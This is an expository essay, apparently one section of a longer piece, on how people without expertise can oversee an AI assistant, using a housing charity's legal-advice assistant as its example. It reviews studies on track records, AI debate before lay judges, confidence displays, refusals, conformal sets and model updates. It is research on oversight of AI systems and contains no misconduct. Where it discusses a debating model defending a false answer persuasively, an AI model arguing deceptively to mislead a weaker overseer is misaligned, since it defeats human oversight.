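Some esoteric statements, which only experts can judge, later become exoteric, meaning that anyone can judge them. Goldman's example is the prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only an astronomer could judge it, but on the day anyone will be able to. A novice who sees someone repeatedly make such predictions correctly can infer that the person has expertise.

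The assistant could build a record by stating, before each tribunal hearing, the probability that the landlord will have to return the deposit. The adviser would then write down the result. After 100 hearings the charity could check how well calibrated the forecasts were, without the solicitor's help.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If Kohli's formula for effective votes is applied to these forecasts, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Three models with good records therefore provide little more evidence than one.

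The models in the study also gave near-certain predictions on some questions, probably because the outcomes were in their training data. The correlation was much the same for the 414 questions left after dropping the suspect ones. A track record counts only if the system had no access to the outcomes, so the charity should record the assistant's forecasts before the hearings and not test it on old cases.

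Even an honestly kept record will have gaps. Hearings can take months to arrange, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then. Many mistakes also go unnoticed. If the assistant wrongly tells a tenant that she has no defence, she may move out, and no tribunal will correct the advice. The record would then cover only the tenants whom the assistant encouraged to fight.

### From easy questions to hard ones

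Another hope is that reliability on questions people can check will carry over to harder ones they can't. Suppose the assistant is right on 97% of questions with one legal rule, 94% of those with two and 91% of those with three. These figures fit a 3% chance of error per rule, which would predict 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, for a question with ten rules. But when a question has many rules, they may conflict, and the shorter questions don't test whether the assistant can handle that.

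Most research on this hope concerns training. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen models on 802 simpler instances of tasks such as planning, then tested them on more complex instances. Every training method except the plainest improved results on the complex instances. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the gains were close to zero or negative. If the charity's assistant behaves similarly, training on simple eviction questions might help it with complicated ones, but not with a task that uses the same rules in another way, such as reviewing a tenancy agreement.

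Researchers still disagree about how well training on easy questions prepares a model for hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Hase and colleagues that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard tests as models trained on hard questions, but it also cites studies in which training on hard questions worked better. It criticises many of these studies for dividing questions only crudely into easy and hard.

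A more basic difficulty for an overseer is that the researchers needed hard questions with known answers to test whether training carried over. Their results are evidence about questions that are hard for the model but that somebody could check. An overseer who applies them to questions nobody can check makes a further assumption. A model can also improve on hard questions and still get most of them wrong.

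### Debate before a lay judge

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems should argue for opposite answers before a less knowledgeable judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, the honest side could show the judge a flaw in the other side's case. This is an organised version of Goldman's idea that a novice can learn from how experts handle each other's objections.

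A single adviser offers no such protection. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments by Khan and colleagues in which one model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. As the model got stronger, judges agreed with it more often and became less accurate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people without expertise. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose which statement they believed, read the debate, and then chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

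Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. With a single AI adviser who argued for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged the debates, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 67% for their final accuracy. That range includes the 50% expected from tossing a coin. So debate helped people who started out wrong, but an overseer could not safely act on one lay judge's verdict.

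The verdicts were more accurate when filtered by the judges' confidence or combined across judges. When Carro and colleagues pooled two of their experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, but the 27.6% who stated at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time. Keeping only the confident verdicts is selective classification with people in place of a model. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

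When weaker AI models replaced the human judges, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model. The subject seems to matter too, since human judges reached 70.1% after debates about COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system. All four success rates fell as the system grew stronger, which supports the sceptic's worry.

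The charity could ask a second assistant to argue against each eviction draft. This would be most useful when the objection depends on something the adviser can check, such as the date on the notice. If both assistants have learned the same out-of-date notice period, neither will point out the error.

### Questions that remain out of reach

For some questions, none of these methods works. Suppose the charity has one emergency appointment left and must choose between a family with young children and a disabled man who lives alone. Two solicitors could agree on every fact and still disagree about who should have it. No later event will show which of them was right, and if 15 models all favoured the family, that might only be because their developers had trained them in similar ways.

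One-off strategic advice is hard to check for a different reason. Suppose the assistant recommends that the charity spend its reserves on a test case against the council, and the charity loses. The advice may still have been good, since a case with a 60% chance of success fails four times in ten. An overseer would need about 200 comparable decisions to reliably tell an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time, and a small charity may face only a few in a decade. The overseer also won't learn what would have happened if the charity had kept the money.

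The adviser can still break such a recommendation into parts. Somebody can check the deadline for bringing the case, the court fees and the outcomes of earlier cases, and a mistake in any of them is a reason to reject the advice. If they are all correct, the charity still has to decide whether the possible victory is worth the risk to its other clients.

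## Whether people without the expertise can use these signals

Even a well-calibrated confidence score helps only if somebody reads it correctly and acts on it. If the assistant marks a draft letter about an eviction notice "60% confident", the adviser might pass it to the solicitor, but might also take 60% for a pass mark, or send the letter anyway because it reads well and the tenant is waiting. Researchers have tested whether people read and act on such signals correctly in experiments with thousands of participants, and most of the results are discouraging.

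### Judging answers without any signal

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right from its text alone. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. The models' own probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates, made without seeing those probabilities, scored 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance.

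Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The study's design may explain part of this. The researchers chose questthat covered all levels of model confidence about equally, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right, and anyone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But that can't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how people ranked the answers.

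Longer explanations also misled participants in a second experiment. Explanations of roughly 60 to 120 words raised their confidence more than explanations of 25 to 35 words, and both raised it more than a bare statement of about nine words. The extra text did not help participants spot errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

People also judge a system by its earlier answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of these judgements. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left the estimate unchanged. When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Some participants who saw a correct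 answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2 70B solved the economics problem and got the arithmetic wrong.

A more capable model can be less accurate in use if its successes lead people to trust it on questions it can't answer. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable problems may trust it with all three subjects, and if these are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that whenever one model correctly answers everything another does and more, some pattern of human choices makes the weaker one more accurate in use, unless one of the models is always right or always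 wrong.

Their evidence that this happens in practice is weaker. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored best for a user who would rely on a model only when at least 50% sure of it. For a user who had to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca 7B scored best, at 0.392. For a user this strict, the score is roughly the average doubt people had about the questions a model got wrong, so the two models differ by about one percentage point of doubt. The reversal also depends on 500 sampled pairs of questions and a statistical model of people's beliefs.

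In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that questions people consider easy were also easier for the models. But the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions in which either the models made no errors or people reliably caught them. Schellaert concludes, in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that "user supervision to correct errors is not the solution". The team later published dozens of similar failures from newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are anecdotes about models from 2024, and Queen and Zou found that many failures from that period have since faded.

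Expertise does not fully protect people either. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) gives the main figures for the 758 participants. On creative product work, which suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced 40% higher-quality work. A second task had them compare a spreadsheet with interviews, and MIT Sloan explains that the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would make an error. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

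The task was designed to make GPT-4 err, so the experiment doesn't show how often consultants run into such tasks. But most of them could solve this one unaided, and many still accepted GPT-4's wrong answer. The housing adviser, who can't answer eviction questions alone, would probably find it harder to reject a wrong answer.

Current models make far fewer mistakes than these, but people may be no better at spotting the ones that remain. For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write true and false answers to the same questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the true answers only about 0.8 points more accurate than the false ones. Because the models wrote the false answers on request, the result tests people's judgement, not how often those models are wrong.

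### Trusting less, or trusting in the right places

A signal that "reduces over-reliance" may simply make people trust the assistant less, or it may make them distrust the right drafts. Suppose the adviser receives 100 drafts, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong:

| | Right drafts used | Wrong drafts used | Share of used drafts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 72 | 18 | 20% |
| A general warning | 48 | 12 | 20% |
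| A signal that singles out doubtful drafts | 72 | 6 | 8% |

The general warning prevents six wrong letters, which may be worthwhile if errors are serious. But the letters that go out are no more reliable than before, and the solicitor has to check 24 more drafts that were already right. The second signal prevents twelve wrong letters without adding any checks of correct drafts. An experiment that includes only wrong answers can't distinguish the two effects, because both appear as less reliance on the AI.

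### Hedged wording

The simplest way for a model to convey doubt is to state it. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident when the wording was more certain, whichever model had written the explanation.

The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of how confident the model was. To estimate the effect of honest hedging, they kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used a system whose hedges consistently matched its confidence. Real users might learn to read such hedges better, or get used to them and stop noticing them.

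In the multiple-choice experiments, honest hedging did not make participants' own answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had no better answer to replace it with. The adviser can send a doubtful draft to the solicitor, so experiments without that option may understate how much a signal could help the charity.

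How an AI system phrases its uncertainty can affect how much people rely on its wrong answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Scores, labels and highlighted words

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail about uncertainty helps. They gave 192 people who did not work in medicine eight difficult medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, four right and four wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each argument for or against the answer, and the last saw doubtful words shaded in red.

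| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Single score | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Score for each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, but agreement rose about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Participants who saw the diagram seem to have treated it as a substitute for checking. They opened fewer links and searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without a display.

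The poor result may be due partly to the uncertainty scores and not only to the readers. The researchers did not select answers with accurate scores, and they suspect that the model was often overconfident. But the charity would have the same problem if it displayed its supplier's scores without first comparing past scores with the solicitor's marks.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested simpler indicators on a much larger group. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about a house plant, a physics problem or the starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong dose was five times the right one. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a phrase. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77, only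 slightly above the 3.62 for answers marked low-confidence.

The type of indicator had a small effect on participants' trust before they learned whether the answer was right, but no effect afterward. The later result is only weak evidence against the indicators, because an adviser has to decide before learning whether the answer is right and doesn't need an indicator after that.

The effect may be small partly because people disagree about what confidence means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident system had already checked its work. Several switched between meanings during the interview. An adviser who thought "85% confident" meant "already checked"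 would skip the check the number was supposed to prompt. The charity could avoid some of this confusion by replacing the percentage with a sentence such as "The solicitor found 15 in every 100 past drafts with this score to be wrong."

### Refusals

A refusal is harder to misread than a percentage, since it gives no answer to use. But people dislike refusals. Nahar and colleagues asked 599 people to rate 18 responses each. Depending on the group, none, two or four of these were refusals, and the rest were split evenly between true and false answers. Participants were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal, for example by saying that the AI had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 in the group that saw two refusals,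 but made no significant difference in the group that saw four.

This gives developers who want satisfied users a reason to let models guess, in addition to the test-score incentives that Kalai and colleagues describe. It also means the charity shouldn't choose an assistant by asking its advisers which one they like.

Nahar and colleagues did not find that refusals made people trust the remaining answers more. They had wondered whether this would happen, since a system that sometimes declines might be more careful when it does answer. The participants were right not to trust these answers more, because half of the answers were false in every group, whether or not the system sometimes refused. The experiment does not show whether people would notice if refusals did remove the worst answers, as a good confidence filter would.

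### Sets of candidate answers

The most encouraging evidence concerns conformal prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with preregistered main comparisons. Participants had to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choose the emotion in an online comment, or say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set, which could contain more or fewer than three. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often.

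People answered more accurately with conformal sets than with three fixed options or no help on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59% of the time with conformal sets and 55% with three options. The conformal sets were smaller on average, and their size showed people how sure the model was. They helped most when they contained a single option, although such sets can be wrong more often than the stated error rate.

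The model alone was still more accurate than the people it was helping on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, its first choice was right 67% of the time, 8 points more than people using its conformal sets. The sets contained the right answer 92% of the time, and people chose an option from the set about as often, so most of their errors came from choosing the wrong option within the set. Cresswell and colleagues had not shown them which option the model ranked most likely. On photographs, people did better than the model overall. But for objects that the model often misidentified, such as bandages and batteries, its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

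A similar loss occurs with chatbots. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a study by Bean and others in which members of the public used leading models to identify medical conditions. They identified the conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used their ordinary sources of information.

Even someone who understands a set perfectly may not know what to do with it, because the right action can depend on probabilities the set doesn't show. Suppose the assistant returns the set "assured, lodger" for two tenants, giving the first a 70% chance of being an assured tenant and the second a 55% chance. Suppose also that these probabilities are calibrated, that wrongly treating someone as assured costs £100, and that referring a case to the solicitor costs £40. Acting on "assured" has an expected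 cost of 30% × £100 = £30 for the first tenant, so the adviser should act. For the second, the expected cost is 45% × £100 = £45, so the adviser should refer the case.

Hullman and colleagues argue that there is therefore no best way to use a prediction set until somebody chooses a strategy. They note that prediction sets suit a cautious decision-maker who wants the best result in the worst case. That person would refer both tenants, because a possible loss of £100 is worse than a certain cost of £40. A charity with little solicitor time might not want to be so cautious.

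They also object to judging decisions by whether they turn out to be accurate. A doctor who sees features that most often indicate melanoma is right to act on that diagnosis, even if this patient turns out to have psoriasis. The doctor may be right to follow up on melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma is much worse than missing psoriasis. Accuracy was a reasonable measure in Cresswell and colleagues' trial, where every mistake counted the same, but it would be a poor one for an adviser, whose mistakes about forms and evictions have very different consequences.

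### Advice makes people less willing to say "I don't know"

The charity's arrangement depends on the adviser recognising when a question needs the solicitor. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that AI advice can undermine this recognition. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI's advice would usually be wrong.

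In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The next experiment was the first to pay some participants for accuracy, and it also measured confidence. Among those who weren't paid for accuracy, AI advice raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the rate of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

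Financial incentives helped somewhat. When a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing, people asked for AI advice less often and were right more often. Under Chow's rule, people facing those payoffs should answer only if they are more than 50% sure of being right. With AI available and a reminder before every question, people responded "I don't know" 8% of the time, up from 2% without payoffs. That was still far below the 41% among people with the same payoffs and no AI. The effect was much the same when the advice appeared automatically.

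In these experiments, people rarely held back from answering when a plausible answer was on the screen, even if they were free to and would have benefited. The results don't show that AI makes people less accurate in general, because the researchers arranged for it to be wrong. The stronger models that the researchers checked were often right on all but the hardest question, so someone used to such models could reasonably have expected good advice. The charity's adviser holds back by referring a case to the solicitor, and referrals may fall once the assistant supplies a draft for every question, whatever the quality of the drafts. The charity could ask the adviser to decide whether a case needs the solicitor before the draft appears, or have the software withhold drafts that score below the threshold.

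### What has helped

In their review of such experiments, Blanchard and colleagues find that people rely less on wrong answers when the answers come with sources or visibly contradict themselves. Explanations without sources can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They suggest this is because sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations only make it feel complete.

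Checking sources fits people's existing habits. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, looking things up online and reading the AI's sources were among the most common ways to check an answer, and asking the AI how confident it was among the least common. But interviewees said they skip the sources when in a hurry, and some had found links to pages that didn't exist. A source also helps the adviser only as far as they can understand it. The adviser can, however, look for inconsistencies without knowing any law, by rewording the question.

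General warnings have done little. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its advice on diagnoses. Such a warning applies equally to every answer, so it could at best make people trust the AI less overall.

Telling people where a particular system fails looks more promising. In a study by Cabrera and others, which the same review describes, short descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people in three domains catch errors and rely on it more appropriately. For the charity, such a description might be "This assistant gets six in ten eviction questions wrong." Mozannar and colleagues have tried to use examples to teach people where a system fails. General training in how to use AI is no substitute. One of the two groups of consultants with GPT-4 had received an overview of prompt engineering,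 but both groups did worse than their colleagues without AI on the task designed so that GPT-4 would fail.

Practice with feedback should help for the same reason. Cresswell and colleagues gave participants 20 practice examples and showed them the right answer after every response. Participants who saw conformal sets then chose an answer from the set about as often as its stated hit rate warranted. But every group received this feedback, so we can't tell from the trial how much it contributed to the result.

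The charity already has the material for such practice. The adviser could read 40 drafts from the file, ten on each topic, guess which are right, and then see the solicitor's marks. On average, six of the ten eviction drafts and fewer than one of the ten deposit drafts would be wrong, so the adviser would be unlikely to miss the main weakness but could easily miss rarer ones. A fault that affects one draft in fifty has about a 45% chance of appearing in none of the 40.

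### After an update

The adviser's knowledge of the assistant's weak spots can become harmful when the supplier replaces the model. Suppose the adviser has learned to send every eviction question to the solicitor and use the other 850 drafts in the file, of which 110 are wrong. A new model gets 135 of the 150 eviction questions right instead of 60, but only 255 of the 300 deposit questions instead of 285. Its overall accuracy rises from 80% to 84.5%, but an adviser who keeps to the old rule now uses 140 wrong drafts instead of 110, and sends the solicitor 135 eviction questions that the assistant would have answered correctly.

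Bansal and colleagues described this problem in 2019. An update that makes a system more accurate can make its users less accurate if it introduces errors where they have learned to trust the system. None of the experiments above replaced the system after people had got used to it, so they provide no direct evidence on how quickly people adjust. The adviser in the example would have little chance to adjust, because the wording of a deposit draft would not show that the system had become less reliable on deposits, and the adviser no longer uses the eviction drafts, which have improved.

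General habits, such as opening the source or asking twice, should still work after an update, but knowledge of where an assistant fails applies to only one version. After each update, the charity would have to revise the solicitor's marks and repeat the practice session with fresh examples. If that is too much work, the software could automatically send questions on weak topics to the solicitor. Somebody would still have to revise the list of topics after each update, but the advisers would not have to relearn where the assistant fails.
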